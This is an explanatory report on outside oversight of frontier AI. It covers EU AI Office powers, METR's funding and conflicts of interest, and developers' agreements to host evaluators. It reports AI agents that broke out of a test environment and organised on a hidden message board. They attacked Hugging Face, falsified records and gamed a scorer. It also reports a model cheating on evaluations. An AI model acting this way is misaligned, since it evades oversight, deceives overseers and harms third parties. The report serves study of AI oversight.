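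According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Office can evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of member states, if the answers don't give it enough information to judge compliance. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel. That panel consists of 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The Commission can demand access through an API, the interface software uses to send questions to a model, or by other technical means, including source code. It can also appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

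*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, allows this access to include the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the servers that run it, and everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the testers did, so the company can't study the tests and prepare for the next round.

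According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can respond to a bad result by requiring the developer to reduce the risk, restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it. In an urgent case, it can act before opening formal proceedings and keep a model off the market on a preliminary finding that the developer broke the law.

The Act calls most of these demands "requests", but a developer that ignores one or refuses access to a model can be fined. The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission sends the developer its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

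These powers are of limited use for pre-deployment testing. Developers have to tell the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, so the Office could ask questions early. But it can evaluate a model only on one of the two grounds, and the procedure doesn't require developers to delay a release for an evaluation. AISI, which has no such powers, routinely gets access to models before their release.

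### What the Commission has done with its powers

The AI Office spent the year before August 2026 in technical talks with developers. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a European Commission document, calls those talks "a first tool of choice" and says the new enforcement powers are for cases where talks aren't enough.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on sale. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.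 The letters were titled "Simple request for information", but a model provider that fails to answer can be fined.

The Commission then toughened its language. The German report *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (KIberblick, 2026) says that on 11 September Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier called the Act "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews story that the Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks on other companies.

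"Investigating" was probably too strong a word for what the Office was doing. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology, told Portuguese journalists in November that requests for information always come first and that investigations were also possible. She said that every company had answered the August letters and that the Office was still analysing the replies. On 6 November it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* lists them: how many incidents there were, what kinds occurred in Europe, which models caused them, and what the companies had changed since.

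No evaluation, corrective order or fine appears to have followed in the four months to early December, a short time for a new regulator. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, much as they did under the EU's data protection law. The claim that a public body can compel access is stronger in the EU than in Britain or the United States, but the evidence for it is a legal text, and nobody yet knows whether a developer would hand over its weights on demand or fight the demand in court.

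Virkkunen also admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. She told ECO, in *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), that companies do report incidents but sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. The office's right to demand answers is of limited use when it hasn't heard about an incident.

### Staff and contractors

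The Commission says that it has built up the "structures and competencies" to use its powers, but gives no staff numbers or testing budget. The best public indication of what it needs comes from the independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code. In July 2025, they asked for 100 staff in the AI safety unit and 200 people in total to implement the Act, in a statement that accompanies the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's copy of the code's text. A safety unit of 100 would have about as many people as AISI has technical staff.

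They worried about the quality of recruits as much as the number. They thought the Commission would lose good candidates to AISI under ordinary EU hiring rules, because AISI recruits in California, pays technical staff well above normal government rates and hires quickly. They also found the Office's existing staff excellent but so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody was assigned to follow developments at the frontier of AI.

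The Office gets some of the capacity it lacks from outside organisations. In November 2026, the consultancy Capgemini announced that it would lead a consortium to assess cyber risks for the Office, with Wavestone, another consultancy, and LNE, France's national testing laboratory. ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* describes the job as modelling the risks, building evaluation tools and assessing models on demand. The Office also has a contract with METR, and Founders Pledge has paid two nonprofits to build manipulation tests for it.

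The AI Office can compel access to a model, but outside experts may well do the testing. For hacking tests, those experts now come mostly from companies, which is a problem for donors who assumed that only nonprofits could do this work.

### What the Code of Practice asks of developers

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary and sets out one way to comply with the Act. Most of the relevant developers have signed it. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter matters only to the few providers of the most advanced models, and the drafters had five to 15 companies in mind. The chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

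For each risk, signatories promise to have independent external evaluators test the model, in addition to their own tests. They can skip the external tests in two cases.

The first is a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been fully assessed. The new model must score at most trivially higher on tests of general and dangerous abilities, and the developer must see no new way for it to cause serious harm. A minor update could qualify, but a new flagship marketed on its higher scores should not. The developer makes this judgement itself but has to justify it to the AI Office.

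The second exception applies when the developer looks for a qualified evaluator and fails to appoint one. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a proper search. The developer may then go ahead, provided it accounts for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is easier to use when evaluators are scarce. If a donor funds another competent group, a developer's claim that it could not appoint an evaluator becomes less plausible, and in that sense the law makes the donation more valuable.

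To qualify, an evaluator must know the risk in question, have experience testing models, protect its information properly and agree to keep commercial secrets. It must also have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. An evaluator that relies on one company's fees for its income would seem to fail this requirement, though a single paid job might not amount to dependence. A group funded by grants easily meets it. But the definition doesn't obviously exclude government bodies, so a developer could argue that a test by AISI is enough.

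Under the Code, evaluators should get what they need for serious work, including the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, its internal activity and written reasoning. At least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests under the Code, while AISI's standard tests took one to two weeks.

Signatories also promise to give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to their models after release, again including versions with few safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they can't normally delay publication for more than 30 business days. This is the most useful part of the Code for a nonprofit because it comes close to a right to test and publish, but it is weaker than a statutory right. The developer picks the evaluators under criteria that it writes and publishes, and a company can choose not to sign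 the Code and comply with the Act in another way.

### What compulsory access leaves for donors

The redundancy argument should be strongest for the EU AI Office, because a state tester with a right to the weights can see more than any nonprofit. The Office's mandate also covers manipulation and loss of control, which the American cyber benchmark leaves out. Once the Office has shown that it can use its power, a donor who only wants somebody competent to be able to look inside a frontier model could reasonably decide that the EU already provides this.

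Neither the Act's article on evaluations nor the July regulation requires the Commission to publish its findings, and the outside experts it appoints must keep business secrets. The Commission can release information that a company claims is confidential if the public interest outweighs the claim, but only after giving the company time to object. Developers have to publish at most a summary of their risk reports, with sensitive details removed. An expert working for the Commission may therefore see everything but be allowed to disclose very little. Donors would be funding nonprofits that use the Code's free access, which may see less but publish most of what they see.

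Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that even when a regulator has access, developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. Comparing these choices across companies requires little confidential information, so a small nonprofit could do it well.

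Constantin reports that lawyers contest how far the Act reaches. It is doubtful, for example, whether it covers a model like Mythos 5.1 that its developer withholds from Europe, and this summer's attacks happened during tests, not in ordinary customer use. The Commission would not tell journalists which versions of the models were available in the EU, according to KIberblick. The systemic-risk rules also mostly don't apply to less capable models, although a mediocre chatbot can still manipulate a lonely teenager.

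Political pressure could weaken these powers even if no one repeals them. The Commission decides whether to open a case, and it also negotiates trade with the United States. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) warns that enforcement could worsen already tense relations with American developers. The record so far is mixed. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that lawmakers postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment software until December 2027, but the power to fine model providers took effect on time.

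American law may limit the AI Office's access more than American displeasure would. The Code lets signatories redact their reports to the AI Office where national security laws require it. If the US government again barred a company from giving a model to foreigners, the company would probably obey the ban despite the threat of a European fine, as it would with a British one. An American nonprofit is therefore the better backup for the AI Office too.

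Nonprofits can also prompt the Office to act, though the formal routes are limited. The public complaints tool doesn't accept complaints about the duties of model developers, as Help Net Security notes. A separate channel does, but only from companies that build products on someone else's model. The whistleblower tool is for people with inside knowledge. The remaining formal route is through the scientific panel. A nonprofit that finds a dangerous behaviour can bring it to panel members, and an alert from the panel is one of the grounds for an evaluation. The Office also gets some of its information from the press, so a well-documented public finding might be nearly as effective.

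Some nonprofits will want to work for the Commission directly. It can appoint panel members without a competition, choose from a standing list of experts, or put the work out to tender. When it judges whether an expert is independent, it considers shared staff and resources, and contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. Contracts to test models for developers under the Code may therefore count against an evaluator. The Commission also considers its own earlier appointments of the expert, so relying on its contracts instead is risky too. Grants let a group avoid both kinds of contract. They can also pay for designing a test before the Commission has a contract to offer, even if Capgemini ends up running the test.

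## METR: an outside evaluator paid for by donors

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, pronounced "meter") is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. Elizabeth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, started it in 2022 as part of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, the team announced in September 2023 that it would become a separate organisation, and it recently had about 35 employees. AISI has about three times as many technical staff.

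METR's best-known result is that the time horizon of AI agents doubled roughly every seven months over six years. The time horizon is the length of task an agent can complete on its own, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR claims in *Why donate?* that this result is now central to forecasts of when AI will transform the world.

METR used to be wary of presenting itself as an auditor. In an early statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it described its work with OpenAI and Anthropic as informal pilots and said it had no formal arrangements or access commitments for testing new models. It wanted such arrangements, and also offered to help "government or other auditors" run tests that METR had designed.

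METR's role has grown a lot since then. In October 2025 it published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. In 2026 its Frontier Risk Report examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape their developers' control. All four companies took part. METR now investigates incidents too. Much of this work amounts to auditing, but METR still needs an invitation from the developer.

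### Income and free access

METR gets most of its money from donations. Its first large sum came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at the conference organisation TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports that the initiative raised about $38 million for joint work with RAND, a research institute, including about $17 million for METR. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised another $71 million in six months, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*. That is seven times the US centre's annual appropriation, but the $71 million is in commitments, which donors may pay over several years.

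Money no longer seems to be METR's main constraint. Barnes once wrote that fundraising limited METR's recruiting to some degree, especially because pay at AI companies was rising so fast. More recently, when METR was advertising salaries of up to $503,000, she told Business Insider that the problem was talent rather than money. If she is right, new donations will buy less testing per dollar than earlier ones did. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) gives a more positive account of hiring, though, and mentions recruits from top PhD programmes and a new chief operating officer.

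METR does not accept money from AI companies, including fees for its risk assessments, and it has tightened its rule on donations from their employees. Barnes wrote in the same appeal that METR was open to donations from individual employees if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. The ban now also covers donations made at an employee's direction.

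The free access METR does accept includes tokens, the units of text by which developers measure and bill use. METR's *Featured Research* page lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have provided them. Other nonprofits set different limits on what they accept from AI companies. Epoch AI, for example, gets most of its income from grants and donations but also receives funding from large AI companies such as Google, according to its *Support us* page.

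Donors who want METR to check the state should know that governments pay it too. METR has a contract to give the EU AI Office technical help in assessing the risk that humans lose control of AI, and it lists AISI among its funders without giving a sum. AISI chose METR, which it has helped to fund, as the independent reviewer of its own July incident. The payment may have been small, and METR could answer most doubts by publishing the amount alongside the review.

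### Six days at OpenAI

METR's most prominent work of 2026 concerned the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked the company over several days. METR then urged developers to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

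On 29 July OpenAI (2026) announced that METR and another research group, Redwood Research, would assess how its models had behaved. OpenAI was already paying CrowdStrike, a commercial security company, to help check what the agents had done inside the two companies' networks. METR and Redwood, which OpenAI did not pay, would take on the more unusual question of why the agents had done it.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood did the work. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in detail. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises in three visits. The original plan allowed for only the first visit, two days at the end of July. OpenAI invited them back twice in August after they noted in draft reports that the data had gaps.

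The investigators first worked with about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the third visit the investigators had about 1,300, which were nearly all the transcripts from agents that had used the main message board in the incident, and a copy of the board itself. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model involved. OpenAI said it had locked its own researchers out of that model too.

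METR took no fee, but OpenAI gave it free use of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, worth about $400,000 by METR's estimate. That is well under 1% of METR's new commitments, so METR could have paid for this itself and removed one reason to doubt its independence. It could not have bought the rest of OpenAI's help, which included the transcripts, very high usage limits, and a version of Sol without the cyber filters that had at first obstructed the analysis.

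The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their misbehaviour. OpenAI had an interest in the answer, because it would be less embarrassed by a fault in the test than by one in its model.

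The agreement left out three questions from METR's earlier proposal: whether the attack belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded three subjects that a regulator would probably have started with: the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the company's plans to prevent another one.

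OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could publish the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. It allowed METR to print only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private report to the company. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and METR made some edits in response. In return, METR could state at the top of its report whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text did not mention, and METR stated that OpenAI had not.

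### What the investigators found

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The incident began with a hacking test in which some tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat without an automated scorer catching them, although OpenAI had never set up that check. They began to collaborate on large projects to deceive the scorer, and the attack grew out of one of those projects.

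OpenAI initially said, according to The Decoder, that the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that some did look for solutions, so OpenAI's account was more incomplete than wrong. The difference matters for prevention because storing the answers more securely can stop agents from stealing them, but would not stop an agent that is trying to learn how its work will be judged.

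The transcripts also show that the agents were organised. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks, but at least one refused because it considered the activity malicious. METR found that over 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified, though every case it found was a small, obvious trial. The agents were mostly trying to fool the scorer and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

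Most of the activity came from an unreleased internal model. Greenblatt estimates that roughly 5% of it came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could use. Someone who tested only OpenAI's public products would have missed the model that did most of the damage.

OpenAI published its own account on the same day, 26 August. It was 37 pages long and METR's was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The two reports are not fully independent, because METR worked from OpenAI's data and OpenAI drew on METR's findings. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not vouch for anything in it.

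### What the investigators could not establish

METR believes it had a bit over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the message board. Some agents also communicated elsewhere, and many transcripts lack small parts. METR could not rule out that agents had altered or deleted some records, or falsified others too subtly for it to notice. These gaps probably do not affect the main findings, since only a great deal of missing data could reduce the count of attackers from 700 to a handful.

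The method of analysis is a bigger worry. Many of the transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so METR delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself played a minor part in the attack. METR says these agents were often unreliable. In one case an agent failed to make clear that an action was plainly malicious and deceptive, and a second agent assigned to review the case suggested the first had been too harsh. METR found no sign that either did this on purpose. But a developer whose models had learned to protect one another could defeat this method completely. Even an evaluator with more money and staff would have to use AI to read so much text.

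Greenblatt, Wijk and Cotra also could not run experiments on the main model, so they could not vary the situation to see what made the behaviour more or less likely. They could describe what the agents wrote about their reasons, but it is harder to know whether those reasons fully explain the behaviour.

Some readers thought OpenAI's terms disqualified the report. On the forum LessWrong, where a version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* was posted, one commenter praised the investigators but blamed OpenAI, writing that no other industry would call such work independent when the company could edit the text and decide whether to invite METR back. Another pointed out that the agents had gained administrator rights over some of OpenAI's own systems, which the agreement excluded from the investigation. A third considered the report limited but much better than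 having only OpenAI's version.

METR concedes part of the criticism. It knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and it writes that this affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its substantive claims. This pressure is more troubling than the free tokens because METR cannot remove it by raising more money. But a report softened to please OpenAI would hardly have opened with 700 agents attacking another company, so the pressure seems more likely to have affected tone and detail than the main findings.

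### State accounts of the same attack

It is unclear whether any government has published a comparable account of the Hugging Face attack. AISI's report on its own July incident is similar but covers different agents in different tests. The European Commission, despite its legal powers, was still asking OpenAI basic questions on 6 November, ten weeks after METR's findings became public.

The comparison is a little unfair to the Commission, which was asking about several incidents and the company's remedies, and has to act on evidence that will stand up in court. The Commission can also demand answers even if OpenAI is unwilling to give them, including answers to the questions that OpenAI kept out of METR's agreement. METR could move faster because OpenAI wanted its involvement, but it would have had nothing to publish if OpenAI had chosen not to share information.

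### A measurement METR did not trust

METR's June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates how the organization treats weak evidence. The model cheated on some of the tasks METR uses to measure time horizons. Counting a cheated task as a success gives a much longer horizon than counting it as a failure. METR gave three values, depending on how it scored the cheating, and warned that its figures were not robust.

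A single number would have hidden the main finding, that the model's repeated cheating had undermined the test, though it would have attracted more attention and been easier to compare with earlier models. Business Standard, citing Business Insider, reports that METR has since found an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly using hidden information to cheat on hard evaluations. METR has also published notes on how far its time horizons depend on modelling assumptions, which critics can use to attack its best-known result.

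AISI, too, admits uncertainty about its tests, as it did with the GPT-6 Astra simulation. A nonprofit can probably publish uncertain results more easily, since nobody will mistake its paper for government policy. But openness about methods is of limited use when the developer controls the data, as METR's next large report showed.

### Anthropic's redactions

On 5 November 2026 METR published a study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the company gave METR internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and let it interview employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that help from AI explained much of the gain. The uncertainty is wide, and the blogger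 thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other unpublished data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". No outsider could have found this without seeing both versions. METR published this finding while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares on the stock market later that month.

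Anthropic removed a good deal from METR's report before publication. METR said the redactions limited how it could communicate its more detailed estimates, and thezvi quotes it as saying that the redactions covered some of the key findings behind its conclusions about risk. He adds that the analysis of what might slow the acceleration was also removed. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster.

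His second reason is a good one if the acceleration is dangerous, and it resembles the case for classifying a test of biological weapons. But Anthropic made the decision about its own affairs, and readers had to trust METR's conclusions without seeing the basis for them. In this respect a donor-funded report can be rather like the US centre's unpublished assessments, although METR did at least publish its conclusion and say that something was missing.

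### Donors with a stake in developers

Refusing developers' money does not help much if the donors profit from developers. In a September 2026 post on X that drew nearly five million views, the writer Kevin Bass alleged that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic helps fund two philanthropic bodies, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, which support METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported the claims without verifying them.

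The first part of the chain has some support. According to Forbes, as cited by Protos, Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Forbes estimated that the stake was worth $500 million that November, and later that it was up to 0.8% of the company. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, 0.8% would be worth more than $7 billion. Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in the couple's foundation and bring them no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, who heads Coefficient Giving, wrote that the shares did not literally go to his organisation.

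The link to METR is much weaker. Neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures appears on METR's list of funders. The list ends with "many others", so either could still be a funder, but Protos' account documents no payment from either to METR.

Such a payment, if it existed, would create a conflict of interest, because a foundation that holds Anthropic shares has more to give away when the company does well, even if its founders gain nothing personally. Protos also relays a commenter's point that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, is married to Daniela Amodei, the sister of Anthropic's chief executive. Neither tie shows that anyone influenced an evaluation, but both give a grantmaker a reason to stay out of decisions about groups that evaluate Anthropic, and to say publicly that it has done so.

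METR's November report is some evidence against the accusation, because it contradicted Anthropic's own risk report at an awkward moment. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because investors may well have been pleased to learn that the company was improving its models twice as fast as before.

### Friends and former colleagues

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) makes a broader case against METR and answers the title's question with "No". Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre, Constellation, which hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people he was auditing would generally have a conflict of interest. Under similar rules for evaluators, Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing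 Anthropic.

METR also employs former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to El Destape. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has publicly questioned METR's links to people and investors connected with Anthropic. Former employees may go easy on old colleagues or hope to work with them again. But they may also know where a company tends to hide its problems, and few people have learned to test frontier models without working for a company that builds them.

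Government institutes recruit from the same small group. The US centre hired Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic, and Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI. Christiano also led the Alignment Research Center when METR was part of it. A government can at least impose binding rules on its staff, such as a waiting period before they join a company they have tested. METR can write similar rules into its contracts, but no law requires it to.

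METR relies mainly on disclosure in its reply. It promises to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and to state any that remain in its assessments of companies. Gyges could make much of his case from METR's own admissions, which shows that the policy has some effect. But disclosure leaves the friendship in place, and readers have to guess how much it mattered. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) describes another evaluator's policies in the same area.

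Recusal would go further by keeping people with close ties to a developer out of any work on it. This is difficult for an organisation of 35, most of whom may know someone at Anthropic. Donors could help by paying for larger teams and for recruits from outside the San Francisco Bay Area, where METR and the leading American developers are based.

### Concentration, and donors who change their minds

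METR argues that relying on a wide range of donors keeps its evaluations independent. Its donor list is varied, including Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, and funds that pool many people's money. But the list gives no amounts, so an outsider cannot tell whether the income is evenly spread or one donor provides half of it.

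METR could disclose its funding more fully, as MATS, a nonprofit that trains AI safety researchers, does. MATS's *Financial Transparency* page lists gifts with their dates and amounts. It shows that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave MATS about $15.5 million in two payments in 2025, both through intermediaries. MATS also discloses free OpenAI products that it values at $120,000. If METR published a similar table, readers could judge how much it depends on any one funder.

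Coefficient Giving is also a large donor to Epoch AI. If it lost interest in AI safety, or its donors' investments lost much of their value, several nonprofits would run short of money at the same time. This would be a common-cause failure, like the one a developer can produce by refusing access. Judging by its donor list, METR seems less exposed to this than Epoch AI or MATS, but some of its other donors may follow one another's advice.

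Donors can also change what an evaluator studies without withdrawing money. El Destape notes that some of METR's funders have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good and whose members have long worried about AI escaping human control. METR works on much the same risk. The researchers may have chosen that subject first and then found donors who agreed, but an evaluator that wanted to study biased hiring software would still have to look for money elsewhere.

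Governments' priorities are no steadier than donors', since ministers changed AISI's agenda by announcement in 2025, though AISI does have a budget planned to 2029–30. METR's announcements do not specify how long its funding commitments last. A donor who wanted to protect METR from sudden changes in donors' priorities could offer unrestricted money for several years and publish the terms.

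## The September 2026 pledges to host outside evaluators, and who would pay them

METR could return to OpenAI in August only because the company invited it back. In an essay on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered evaluators a more lasting arrangement. He committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators with roughly the access of an employee, and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day to match the commitment. Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

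The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, says that in the negotiations that followed, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as of 5 October. It says they feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That restriction would be hard on a field with so few experienced groups. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its talks, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over full reports.

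Evaluators had published their own minimum conditions in a letter in September. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter, including AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord lists four measures, including independent evaluation by an outside auditor. The accord doesn't explain how these evaluations should work, so disputes about access and publication remain unresolved. It is voluntary, and companies face no legal penalty for ignoring it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

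The accord may still make it awkward for the signatories to have no outside auditor. But a company could probably satisfy it by hiring a commercial firm that reports only to its management, which would be much less than Amodei and Altman had promised.

### Anthropic's terms for METR

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that Anthropic is encouraging its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues.

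Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing what they cover. These terms, which no law required, are much better than those METR had a year earlier. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety experiments on an open-weight model, a nondisclosure agreement required it to submit its post to OpenAI for approval.

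It is less clear how narrow the categories are. Anthropic redacted some key findings from METR's November report, but METR began that work before the embedding agreement, so the redactions may have followed older terms. If Anthropic can still remove such material under the new agreement, METR's right to publish is weaker than it sounds.

Only METR has this level of access. Anthropic is setting up three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish, while those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic told Reuters that it keeps the right to approve what new evaluators publish while they learn how its models work and build a relationship with the company.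 Requiring approval is understandable for weapons research, but it also gives new evaluators a reason to soften criticism in their first reports, since Anthropic decides whether to move them to a higher tier.

Some security specialists welcomed the METR agreement, while others doubted that a team of six could do the job. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing permanent inspectors in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, replied that banks get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff and decades of experience. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. METR can't easily send more people, because six is already about a sixth of its staff.

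Employee-level access may also change what employees write down. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, has warned that opening internal evaluations to outside scrutiny may discourage companies from examining themselves rigorously. An engineer who knows outsiders will read an incident report may write it more cautiously. Private interviews could recover some of the information left out, and METR had asked for these the day before the announcement.

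### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that California had just sued the company, claiming that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". The four have different tasks, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes in detail:

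- Apollo Research is sending a team of six for four months. It will examine whether training encouraged models to work covertly against their developers, whether they have done so in tests or internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results. It can set its own priorities within that run.
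- Transluce will spend six weeks judging the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. The two organisations intend to follow this with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, with broader access.
- Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns.

The publication terms also vary. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions, but it can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer says the company skipped a safety test, but OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo finds no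 other evidence, Apollo can only report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its findings.

Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An unreleased internal model was responsible for most of the activity in the Hugging Face attack, so this restriction could hide results about the kind of model that most needs outside scrutiny.

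thezvi thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy the White House accord but fall short of Altman's pledge. They are short pilots, the evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages, and they can speak only to certain employees. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI itself concedes that the scope of METR's first assessment is narrower than METR had proposed.

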